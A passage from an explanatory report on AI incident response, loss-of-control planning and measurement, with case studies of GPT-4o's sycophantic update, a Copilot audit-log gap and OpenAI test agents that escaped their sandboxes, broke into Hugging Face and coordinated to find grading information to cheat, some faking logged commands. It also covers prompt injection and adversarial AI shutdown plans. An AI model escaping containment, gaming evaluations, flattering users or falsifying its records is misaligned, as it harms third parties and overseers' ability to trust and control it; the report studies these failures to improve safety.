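**Containment.** Microsoft advises teams to stop the harm before they investigate its cause, then do both in parallel. The practice turns off automatic booking and sends every message to a receptionist. Responders to a cyberattack sometimes let the attacker continue for a while to gather evidence, which Nelson and colleagues warn can be dangerous, but the practice has no such reason to wait.

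**Investigation.** The team establishes what happened, why, and how many people it affected. Counting the people affected is often among the hardest parts of incident response. If the assistant misjudges ten emergencies a month and has been running for six months, there may be about 60 cases, and the receptionist found only one. The practice has to search the old messages because some of those patients may still be waiting.

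**Repair.** The practice adds the filter that sends messages about certain symptoms to a nurse. It tests the filter on the old messages, turns automatic booking back on and checks the results.

**Disclosure.** The practice informs the affected patients, the supplier and any authority the law requires it to notify. The supplier should warn its other customers, since their assistants may be making the same mistake.

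**Post-mortem.** Nelson and colleagues recommend a report on the incident, the response and the lessons learned. A useful report would explain why nobody had tested the assistant with messages about chest pain, rather than just conclude that the model made an error. It would also assign someone to update the threat model, the impact assessment and the test set.

### Why AI incidents are harder to investigate and repair

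An AI model's answers vary, so investigators may not see a failure again when they repeat the message that caused it. If the model mishandles a message in 5% of attempts, an investigator who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no failure at all (0.95¹⁰). The investigator would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Failing to reproduce a problem is therefore weak evidence that the report was wrong. Investigators need the original exchange, the model version, its instructions and any documents it read.

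The same problem affects repairs. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of a repair, with tests under varied conditions, because a single successful test is weak evidence that the repair worked. To be 95% confident that the repaired assistant misjudges fewer than one message in 2,000, the practice would have to check about 6,000 messages, or roughly nine days' worth, without finding a mistake.

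A model's behaviour may result from a combination of training data, later fine-tuning, the user's message and the documents it retrieved, so there is no single faulty line of code to correct. Investigators may narrow down the causes without isolating one, and Microsoft advises teams not to wait until they are certain before acting. Retraining can change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, so it needs much wider testing than a small correction to ordinary code. In the meantime, the company usually has to change the system around the model.

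The evidence is sensitive, because logs of an AI assistant contain private conversations. Many AI systems keep few logs, delete them early or remove identifying details. This protects users but can prevent investigators from learning what a user saw or which data the model used. If the medical practice deletes all messages after a day, it cannot find the other patients with urgent symptoms, but if it keeps them indefinitely, an intruder could steal years of health information. It could keep messages for a limited time and let only a few people open them, but it has to decide this before an incident, because it cannot recover logs it never kept.

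Good logs are useful only if investigators know how to combine them. In June 2026, Microsoft published a guide to reconstructing incidents in Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. The guide covers prompt injection, jailbreak attempts, exposed credentials and suspected access to data.

Responders may also have to read or watch graphic, violent or exploitative material for days. Microsoft recommends scheduled breaks, structured handovers and support from colleagues, partly because exhausted people make worse decisions.

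### Which response to choose

A company can respond to an AI incident in several ways. The speeds below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared each option in advance.

| Response | Speed | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Filter messages or answers | Minutes to hours | Blocks some harmless requests, while attackers can reword theirs |
| Change the model's instructions | Minutes to hours | The model may not follow the new instructions, or may apply them too widely |
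| Restrict tools or permissions | Minutes to hours | The product can do less for everyone |
| Suspend accounts | Minutes | Innocent users may lose access, and attackers can open new accounts |
| Return to an earlier model version | Hours, if that version is still available | Old faults come back, and connected software may stop working |
| Withdraw the product | Minutes | Everyone loses the service, including people who depend on it |

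The best choice depends on what the team knows. A filter suits a failure with a recognisable pattern, such as messages that mention chest pain. If the team does not yet know the cause, restricting what the assistant can do is safer, because this limits the damage from failures nobody has identified. Suspending accounts helps against deliberate misuse but would not help with the chest-pain booking, because the patient did nothing wrong.

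Withdrawing the assistant stops its mistakes but can also cause harm. If the practice has cut its reception staff, patients with urgent symptoms may have to wait in a long telephone queue. The practice therefore needs another way to handle messages before it can safely switch the assistant off.

Microsoft combines these responses in three stages. It aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, for example by blocking known harmful inputs or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for related cases and extends the protection to them, using automation because there may be thousands. It then repairs the source of the problem over a longer period, which may mean updating a filter or adjusting the model. Microsoft calls lists of allowed and blocked inputs "a losing proposition" as a permanent solution, because attackers adapt.

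Temporary measures can easily become permanent once the immediate danger has passed. Nelson and colleagues suggest setting a time limit for each, such as a few hours for an emergency workaround or two weeks for a less urgent one. The deadline gives someone a reason to check whether the permanent fix is in place.

### Microsoft's programme and its Bug Bar

The Microsoft Security Response Center investigates problems with the company's products. Outside researchers report through its online portal, users through feedback tools in the products, and employees through several channels, one of them anonymous. Microsoft also pays rewards for some reports, including some about AI products.

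At Microsoft, experts assess the reports from the portal. If a concern needs an incident response, specialists assemble a team and coordinate the investigation, mitigation and communication. Microsoft says it typically conducts a post-mortem afterwards.

In 2025, Microsoft formalised incident-response playbooks on 13 topics for its security, product and legal teams. The teams practise with readiness drills and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined incident. Microsoft gives no results from these exercises, such as how long a team took to contain a simulated failure, so outsiders cannot judge how well the playbooks work.

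Microsoft's Security Response Center rates security flaws on a severity scale called the Bug Bar. The company's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced the AI version, which extends the scale used for its other products. The examples below come from the current version.

| Severity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Critical | Prompt injection lets an attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything; someone copies a confidential model using only its answers |
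| Important | The same prompt injection works only if the user clicks on something; someone reconstructs confidential records from the training data |
| Moderate | Someone can work out whether a particular confidential record was in the training data |
| Low | Someone can work out whether a particular public record was in the training data |

Suppose a referral letter contains hidden instructions to send out another patient's record. Under this scale, the flaw would be critical if the assistant could follow the instructions without any human action, and important if a staff member first had to click a link. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

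Microsoft lists eleven categories of harmful content, including self-harm, hate speech, unfair treatment and help with weapons, but assigns them no severity levels. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, considering the depth of the answer, whether the information was already available, and how the user interacted with the system. The people doing triage must therefore judge for themselves how an answer that encourages suicide ranks against one that contains a slur.

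A dangerous mistake that involves no deception is also hard to fit into Microsoft's categories. The closest category to the chest-pain booking is "information integrity", but Microsoft limits this to false or misleading content created with intent to deceive. The list is not exhaustive, so Microsoft could still investigate such a mistake, but someone who reads the list before reporting might conclude that the company does not want the report.

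### Reading the 2025 case figures

Microsoft's Security Response Center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The centre handles reports about all kinds of Microsoft products, and Microsoft does not say that all 11,000 concerned AI, so the figures cannot be used to conclude that only about 5% of AI reports were serious.

Microsoft also published a breakdown of the cases by impact:

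| Classification | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | 28.0% |
| Not a safety harm | 7.4% |
| Investigators could not reproduce the problem | 4.5% |
| Information disclosure | 21.3% |
| AI-derived harm | 13.0% |
| Spoofing | 7.8% |
| Elevation of privilege | 5.6% |
| Remote code execution (an attacker can run commands on the system) | 5.0% |
| Five smaller categories combined | 7.4% |

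The largest category, "not a vulnerability", covers cases that did not meet the Bug Bar's criteria, even if the reported problem was real. For example, Microsoft does not consider it a vulnerability if someone extracts the hidden instructions that a company gives its AI model. Together with "not a safety harm" and the problems that investigators could not reproduce, this category makes up 39.9% of cases. Some of the problems they could not reproduce may have been real but rare.

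Among the remaining 60.1%, information disclosure accounts for about 35% and AI-derived harm for about 22%. The six STRIDE categories together make up about 62%, so these older security categories still describe most of the problems that Microsoft recognised. However, a team that used only STRIDE could not classify a substantial share of them.

The breakdown classifies cases by what could result, so it does not show how often each type of attack occurred. For example, a prompt injection that exposes someone's email may be counted as information disclosure. Microsoft says researchers continued to report prompt injection frequently, including new forms hidden in images, audio and QR codes, and increasingly reported it in tools that write software.

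The percentages also do not measure harm. A flaw counts as one case whether a researcher found it before any attacker did or it has affected thousands of people. Microsoft calls the data noisy and advises readers to treat the results as directional.

### What a count of reports can show

A rise in reports may mean that a product has become less safe, but it may also mean that more people use it, that monitoring has improved or that people are more willing to report. For example, a product might fail 1,000 times in each of two years. In the first year, people report 2% of the failures, so the company receives 20 reports. The company then adds a reporting button and offers rewards, and the share reported rises to 4%. The number of reports doubles to 40, although the product is as safe as before.

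The opposite error, missing a rise in failures because reports stay flat, is more dangerous. If failures double to 2,000 but users have grown tired of complaining and report only 1%, the company still receives 20 reports. Some harms also go unreported because the people affected cannot see them. For example, if a system gives later appointments to patients who write in poor English, those patients cannot see that others are getting earlier ones.

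A company's rules also affect the count, because people are less likely to report a problem that the company says is out of scope. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. Two companies with equally safe products could publish very different totals if one counts harmful answers and the other counts only security flaws.

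To estimate how often a system fails, a company should check a random sample of its uses, including those nobody complained about. Reports are more useful for discovering that a type of failure exists. One credible report of an emergency booked as a routine appointment is enough reason to test for others like it. Microsoft used its 2025 cases this way, to adjust the safeguards in its Copilot products.

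### China's guidelines for AI emergencies

China issued its *Emergency Response Guidelines for Security of Generative AI Services* in September 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and define four levels of severity. They divide the work into the same four phases that China uses for natural disasters and epidemics: preventing emergencies and preparing for them, watching for early signs, responding when one occurs, and restoring normal service afterwards.

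The guidelines recommend automated, real-time monitoring of what users type and how the model answers. This could catch a harmful pattern before anyone complains, but it also exposes more private conversations to inspection. Companies should also assess their response after an emergency.

Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to set up processes for managing vulnerabilities and other risks and to fix problems promptly. The promise doesn't show how fast they respond in practice. Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, and that measures to prevent a catastrophe are less developed.

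*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked shared frameworks and playbooks for AI incidents as the third most cost-effective priority in AI security. These playbooks would have to cover incidents that involve several companies, such as a model developer, a cloud provider and the business that uses the product.

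### AIR: can an agent respond to its own incidents?

An AI agent can take several harmful actions before a person reads the first alarm. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested whether agents could carry out part of the response themselves.

In one system, developers write rules in plain language. Each rule names a tool whose use triggers a check, describes what counts as an incident and explains how to repair the damage. For example, one rule requires the agent to check, whenever it runs code, whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it deletes the copy, checks that no other sensitive files are exposed and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

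The researchers tested three kinds of agent, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave the agents 750 risky coding tasks, plus 250 risky tasks in a simulated home and 210 in a web browser. The agents refused or failed many of the tasks, but 757 led to an incident. People then judged whether AIR had detected each incident, repaired it and produced a rule that would prevent it from happening again.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
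|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 | All 122 that were reversible | 535 |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

AIR detected 96% of the incidents overall. Of the 567 coding incidents, 445 were in categories the researchers considered irreversible, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online. The agent could learn not to repeat these actions but could not undo them. For such actions, limiting the agent's permissions or requiring a person's approval beforehand would protect users better than responding quickly.

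The researchers also knew what kinds of incident to expect, an advantage they would not have in ordinary use, because they wrote the rules by hand from the risk categories in the test sets. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from a few examples, detection fell to 85% for coding, 89% for the browser and 96% in the simulated home, where the hand-written rules had caught every incident. Some of GPT-5's rules were too narrow, and others included impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

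AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. At the medical practice, that would mean up to 700 false alarms a month if each of its 20,000 monthly messages counted as a task. The checks also made safe tasks take 40–44% longer.

The agent that caused the incident also decides whether an incident has occurred and carries out the repair. This can work when the agent has made a simple mistake and can recognise it afterwards. It is much less reliable if an attacker has manipulated the agent or the agent is trying to hide what it did. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person or a separate checker, but an agent that is confidently wrong would not refer its case to them.

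### Plans for a loss-of-control emergency

Ordinary incident response is designed for cases where someone can still switch the system off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers emergencies in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It builds on earlier plans from the research organisations RAND and Apollo Research.

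He separates accidental loss of control from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against people. In an accidental case, many agents might compete for electricity or money faster than anyone could intervene. He recommends handling this with *circuit breakers*, automatic limits that stop the activity and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. An adversarial AI system could adapt to a fixed limit, so he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures that people authorise step by step.

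| Severity | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks | Network shutdowns and removal of access to computing power |
| Class 2 | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, even at catastrophic cost |

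Responders contain an AI system by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. They then have to remove the threat before restoring these services. An adversarial system might, for example, have left dormant copies on other devices that could start again once the network returned. Ordinary security teams also remove an intruder's hidden ways back in, but AI incident responders might have to search equipment in many countries.

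The response could itself be a disaster, because a long power cut would endanger people who depend on medical equipment and disrupt supplies of food and medicine. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing these services to withstand a shutdown. This would save lives and might also make leaders more willing to act in time.

His framework does not cover how to detect or verify a loss of control. He argues that the response should still work even if detection and verification are poor. This is plausible for a circuit breaker that causes little disruption, since some false alarms are tolerable. It is much harder to accept for a national power cut, because no responsible leader would order one without strong evidence. Responders also need to know whether the AI system is acting deliberately, since the plan recommends different measures if it is.

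Developers can already test the lower levels of response. They can revoke an agent's passwords and cut off its computing power in a closed environment, measure how long this takes and check whether any copies are still running. They can also repeat the test when the person who normally makes the decision is unavailable. Governments can practise authorising a wider shutdown and contacting other countries, but they cannot safely switch off national infrastructure as an experiment, so the most drastic measures are likely to remain untested until someone needs them.

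## What have real incidents shown about what each method catches?

Published accounts of three incidents are detailed enough to show both what went wrong and what people knew beforehand. The incidents were an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, a gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit logs, and a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. In all three, someone had noticed signs of the problem before the company acted on it.

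### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) reported that the model supported users' delusions and their plans to isolate themselves.

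OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

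OpenAI released the update because trial users had responded well, even though testers' impressions conflicted with the good test results. People often enjoy flattery, so a trial that measures what users like is a poor way to detect it, and a larger trial could just have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

The New York Times reported a second account of that decision, which is summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. In this account, the team responsible for the model's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic, and management approved it because users came back more often. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, in which case better tests might have prevented the release. But if the newspaper is right, staff had already found the fault, and the company needed to give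 them more power to stop a release.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in March, before the April update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Withdrawing the update would therefore not necessarily solve the problem behind those emails.

OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend while users complained publicly. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The first mitigation came about three days after the release began, and the withdrawal was complete after about five.

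An impact assessment was the method most likely to anticipate this harm. Microsoft's 2022 form, for example, covered psychological injury. The team would also have needed an up-to-date list of uses, because OpenAI says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. An assessment written when GPT-4o launched in May 2024 could have missed that change. A threat model that covered only attackers would have been little help, since the users who rated the answers were not attacking anything.

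OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. A company that reassesses its product only before major changes could have released this update without a reassessment.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to consider blocking releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement rather than a number. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and consider letting users opt in to an early trial to give feedback. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Tests of single answers could still miss harm that develops over weeks of conversation.

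### The files Copilot opened without a record

When Microsoft 365 Copilot reads and summarises a company's documents, the company's audit log should record which files it opened and for whom. A company might need this log to investigate an employee who took files to a competitor, or to show who had seen a patient's records.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that some of these entries were missing. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without including a link to it, the log did not record that Copilot had opened the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that Korman came across the gap by accident while testing a product feature that relied on the log. An ordinary user could therefore cause the same gap unintentionally, as could a dishonest employee who wanted to.

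Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, although Microsoft still officially listed his report as one it was trying to reproduce. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August, 44 days after he found the flaw. However, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had already described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, about a year before the scheduled fix, according to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025).

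Korman and Microsoft also disagreed about who should be told of the flaw. Microsoft declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. Its first reason was that customers did not need to do anything, because it would install the fix automatically. When Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy, Microsoft said the flaw was "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that the second reason fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. On 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers.

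His objection is strong. An automatic fix makes future logs complete, but customers who rely on older logs in an investigation or lawsuit need to know that entries may be missing.

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft describes an incident that matches Korman's account, without naming the researchers or giving a date. A separate internal system had recorded the activity missing from customers' logs. Microsoft's investigators searched more than 90 million log entries and found no evidence of customer harm and no confirmed exploitation.

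The search is evidence against widespread, obvious theft, and it was possible only because Microsoft kept a second record. But a dishonest employee's request for a summary can look like an honest one, especially if the employee has permission to open the file. Microsoft also does not say what period the search covered, which matters because the flaw had been public knowledge since 2024. Some misuse could therefore have gone unrecognised, even though no exploitation was confirmed.

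Threat modelling was the method best suited to finding this flaw. STRIDE's repudiation category should prompt a team to ask whether the log records every file that Copilot opens. Microsoft has not published its threat model for Copilot, so it is unclear whether its team asked this. The team may have required complete logs but failed to check them by testing a request for a summary without a link. An impact assessment could have identified unauthorised access to private files as a harm, but would have been less likely to reveal the missing log entries.

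Bargury's talk was a clear warning for Microsoft's incident-response programme, which either missed it or did not act on it effectively. Microsoft has since used its internal logging system to speed up other investigations, but similar problems have appeared in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that the tool had not recorded certain administrative actions. Microsoft fixed this by October 2025, but two of the four affected event types later disappeared from some logs again and were still unreliable in March 2026. Copilot Studio is a separate product, so this does not mean that the earlier fix failed, but it does suggest that Microsoft needs to keep testing its logs after each repair.

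### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the agents got around both restrictions through a shared service that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they used previously unknown flaws and login details exposed on the internet to break into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

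Researchers from METR, an independent evaluation group, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could cheat.

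Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

OpenAI lists several earlier warnings in its technical report:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
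|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Leaders of the later response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alarm revealed a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and agents had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline, removed the agents' access and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
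| 19 July | An alarm revealed unusual activity involving the service's credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and investigated |

In early July, the responders closed the flaw they had found and reported it to the service's developer. By 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, agents had found another way to reach the internet. Closing the first flaw had not changed the behaviour that led agents to look for it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the later break-in mainly as a security issue, and only afterwards as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

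Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself, with the help of AI-assisted monitoring. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Agents' activity inside OpenAI's network set off the alarm on 19 July, but that activity had not contributed to the break-in. While investigating the alarm, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the break-in. It disclosed its role the next day.

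OpenAI's response began eight days after the break-in started and 54 days after agents first reached the internet. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents carried out much of the break-in within 13 hours. Even a response the next day could have come too late to prevent much of the damage.

Containment also took time. OpenAI blocked the test and restricted network access on 20 July. By 23 July, it had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version that was still running. To shut down a model quickly, a company needs an accurate record of everywhere the model runs.

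Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It had trouble analysing the attack at first because commercial AI models refused to process the attackers' commands. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Other companies could prepare by choosing and testing such a model before they need it.

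A threat model of the test environment could have revealed part of the danger. Many supposedly separate agents shared the same credentials for one service, which could reach the internet. A team that treated the agents as possible attackers would have had good reason to examine that service. The team could also have asked what a persistent agent might do if it could not solve its task. The team could not have listed the unknown flaws, but it could have added further barriers that did not depend on the service being secure.

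OpenAI did not intend to release the main model, so an impact assessment tied to product releases might never have started. To cover this case, the company would have needed to assess internal tests too, and to consider how those tests could harm organisations not involved in them.

OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. This monitoring had not covered the tests behind the break-in. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on when to escalate a warning and who can stop a test.

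Wijk and colleagues independently investigated the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's response. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7–13 July, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The account of the warnings and OpenAI's response therefore rests mainly on the company's own statements. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should also cover whether the developer's planned changes would address the causes.

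Even the agents' transcripts were not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that investigators evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command than they actually had, though only on a small scale. As in the Copilot case, investigators needed a second record to check the first.

### How hindsight distorts the lessons

People who know how an event ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This *hindsight bias* makes post-mortems hard to interpret. OpenAI's technical report states that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, uses "should have". "Should have" is the stronger claim because it means staff had enough reason to act at the time.

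An outsider can't judge that without knowing how many similar alarms were harmless. Suppose staff see 200 alarms a year like the one on 27 June, and only one comes before a break-in. Stopping the test every time would interrupt 199 tests unnecessarily. That could still be worthwhile if each interruption took an afternoon, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company had used findings from the investigation to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a different incident. A better test would use incidents that played no part in improving the monitor, along with ordinary activity to measure false alarms.

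Even specialists found the attack as a whole hard to predict. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators describes being surprised by it. But OpenAI's staff did not have to predict an attack on another company to notice that agents were on the internet without permission.

The most reliable evidence of foresight is a warning that someone gave before the harm. The GPT-4o testers' comments, Bargury's talk and the observations at OpenAI in May all meet this standard. It is less certain whether a threat model or an impact assessment would have found these problems, because the companies have not published any written beforehand. Even if the method included the right questions, the team could have answered them badly.

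Incidents are also a biased sample. If a team removes a dangerous permission because of its threat model, there may be no incident to study. Researchers could get fairer evidence by giving reviewers pre-release documents from many projects, without revealing which later went wrong, and checking how well the reviewers' warnings matched the outcomes.

### What each method catches

The ratings below are judgements based on these incidents and the studies and assessments discussed earlier. "Good" means the method is well suited to finding the risk, but teams may still miss it.

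| Kind of risk | Threat modelling | Impact assessment | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Good, with large gaps | Weak | Good if the attack leaves a trace |
| Deliberate misuse | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Failure in intended use | Partial | Good | Good if people notice |
| Harm to third parties | Partial | Good if the assessment covers the activity | Weak |
| Unexpected model behaviour | Partial | Weak | Good if staff recognise the signs |
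| Slow or diffuse harm | Weak | Partial | Weak |

**Attack.** Threat modelling gives teams a systematic way to look for attacks, and STRIDE has a category for the Copilot flaw. But both the student teams and the newer AI techniques missed more than half of what they should have found. An impact assessment can include an attack, as the review of Copilot Cowork did with prompt injection, but Microsoft's form does not take a team through the possible attack routes. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the break-in within days, but the Copilot flaw could remove the record a customer would need to notice an attack.

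**Deliberate misuse.** No one was confirmed to have used an AI system to cause harm in any of the three incidents, so these ratings rest on other evidence. Threat models can trace familiar crimes such as ransomware, but they leave out unfamiliar routes to harm, and the biology trial shows how uncertain even one step can be. Microsoft's 2022 impact assessment form covered misuse in less depth than intended uses. Malicious use was among the most frequent subjects of reports to Microsoft's response centre in 2025, so incident response catches some of it, but people who misuse a system successfully are unlikely to report themselves.

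**Failure in intended use.** Impact assessment gets a good rating because it starts from ordinary use. This led the Copilot Health review to consider what users leave out of their questions. Threat modelling can include accidents, such as the OpenClaw agent cancelling paid bookings, but STRIDE has no category that naturally fits the medical practice's chest-pain error. Incident response worked fairly quickly for GPT-4o because the change was sudden and many people noticed. It would work less well for Canadian benefit claimants who do not know that the government owes them money.

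**Harm to third parties.** Impact assessments include questions about people who do not use the system, and Copilot Cowork has a safeguard for employees who do not use it. But an assessment required only for products could have missed OpenAI's internal test. Threat modelling can cover outsiders if the team decides to protect them, as the OpenClaw researchers did with the booking platform's customers. Incident response is weak here because the injured party may have to discover the harm and work out who caused it. For example, Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

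**Unexpected model behaviour.** Threat catalogues already included interference between agents, so OpenAI could have anticipated some of what happened, but not the particular flaws or the scale of the cooperation. Impact assessments depend mostly on failures the team can imagine. Incident responders can observe what a model actually does, which helped OpenAI withdraw the GPT-4o update. But in the weeks before the break-in, staff saw the agents' behaviour without recognising how serious it was.

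**Slow or diffuse harm.** Threat models usually trace a series of steps to a particular event, so they are poorly suited to a gradual loss of judgement or independence. Impact assessments can cover emotional dependence and people who would never complain. Impact assessment gets only a partial rating because Microsoft's published cases do not show that an assessment reduced such harm. Incident response is weak because each conversation may look too minor to report, and users may enjoy the behaviour that harms them. Some GPT-4o users gave a thumbs-up to the kind of answers that OpenAI later withdrew.

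## How do the findings become measurements of risk and of a mitigation's effect?

A developer can learn from a threat model, an impact assessment or an incident report that a harm is possible. To decide whether to release a product, the developer also needs to know how often the harm happens and how much a mitigation reduces it. Microsoft uses systematic measurement to prioritise mitigations and to check whether they work. The chest-pain booking at the medical practice illustrates the whole sequence.

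### Defining a case and building the tests

The practice first names the risk, which is that the assistant treats an emergency as a routine request. It then defines what counts as a case, so that two people who read the same conversation will usually label it the same way. Offering a patient with chest pain an appointment next Thursday is clearly a failure. It is harder to label a reply that offers the same appointment but adds that the patient should call an ambulance if the pain gets worse. If the practice counts this reply as a failure before a mitigation and as acceptable afterwards, the measured failure rate falls even though no patient is safer.

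Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), a research group that applies social science methods to AI testing, treats defining the risk as a separate step. In the four-part framework Microsoft describes, experts first write a comprehensive description of the risk. The team then builds test datasets, labels the system's outputs and combines the labels into a measurement. The first step matters most for harms such as unfair treatment, because people disagree about what those terms mean.

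The practice next builds 5,000 test conversations, each describing an emergency. They should vary in symptoms, wording and language, and some patients should mention the symptom only in passing. The practice also needs a second set of ordinary messages to measure how often a mitigation hinders patients with routine requests, such as repeat prescriptions.

Most real messages are not emergencies, so the failure rate on the main test set will be much higher than the rate across all messages. Suppose 100 of the practice's 20,000 monthly messages describe emergencies. If the assistant mishandles 10% of those, it mishandles ten a month, which is 0.05% of all messages. To interpret a published failure rate, readers therefore need to know what it is a percentage of.

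### A simulated user and an automated judge

At three minutes per conversation, one person would need 250 hours to read 5,000 of them, and would have to start again after every change to the product. Microsoft has therefore automated much of this work with a pipeline that has three main parts:

- the target system, which is the model or product under test
- a simulated user, which is an AI model that Microsoft instructs to behave like an adversary and hold conversations with the target system
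- an automated judge, which is another AI model that labels each conversation according to instructions from human experts

Microsoft compares the judge's labels with human labels and adjusts the judge's instructions where necessary. It then calculates the share of conversations that contain the harm. In the practice's version, the simulated user might be a patient who insists that his chest pain is only indigestion.

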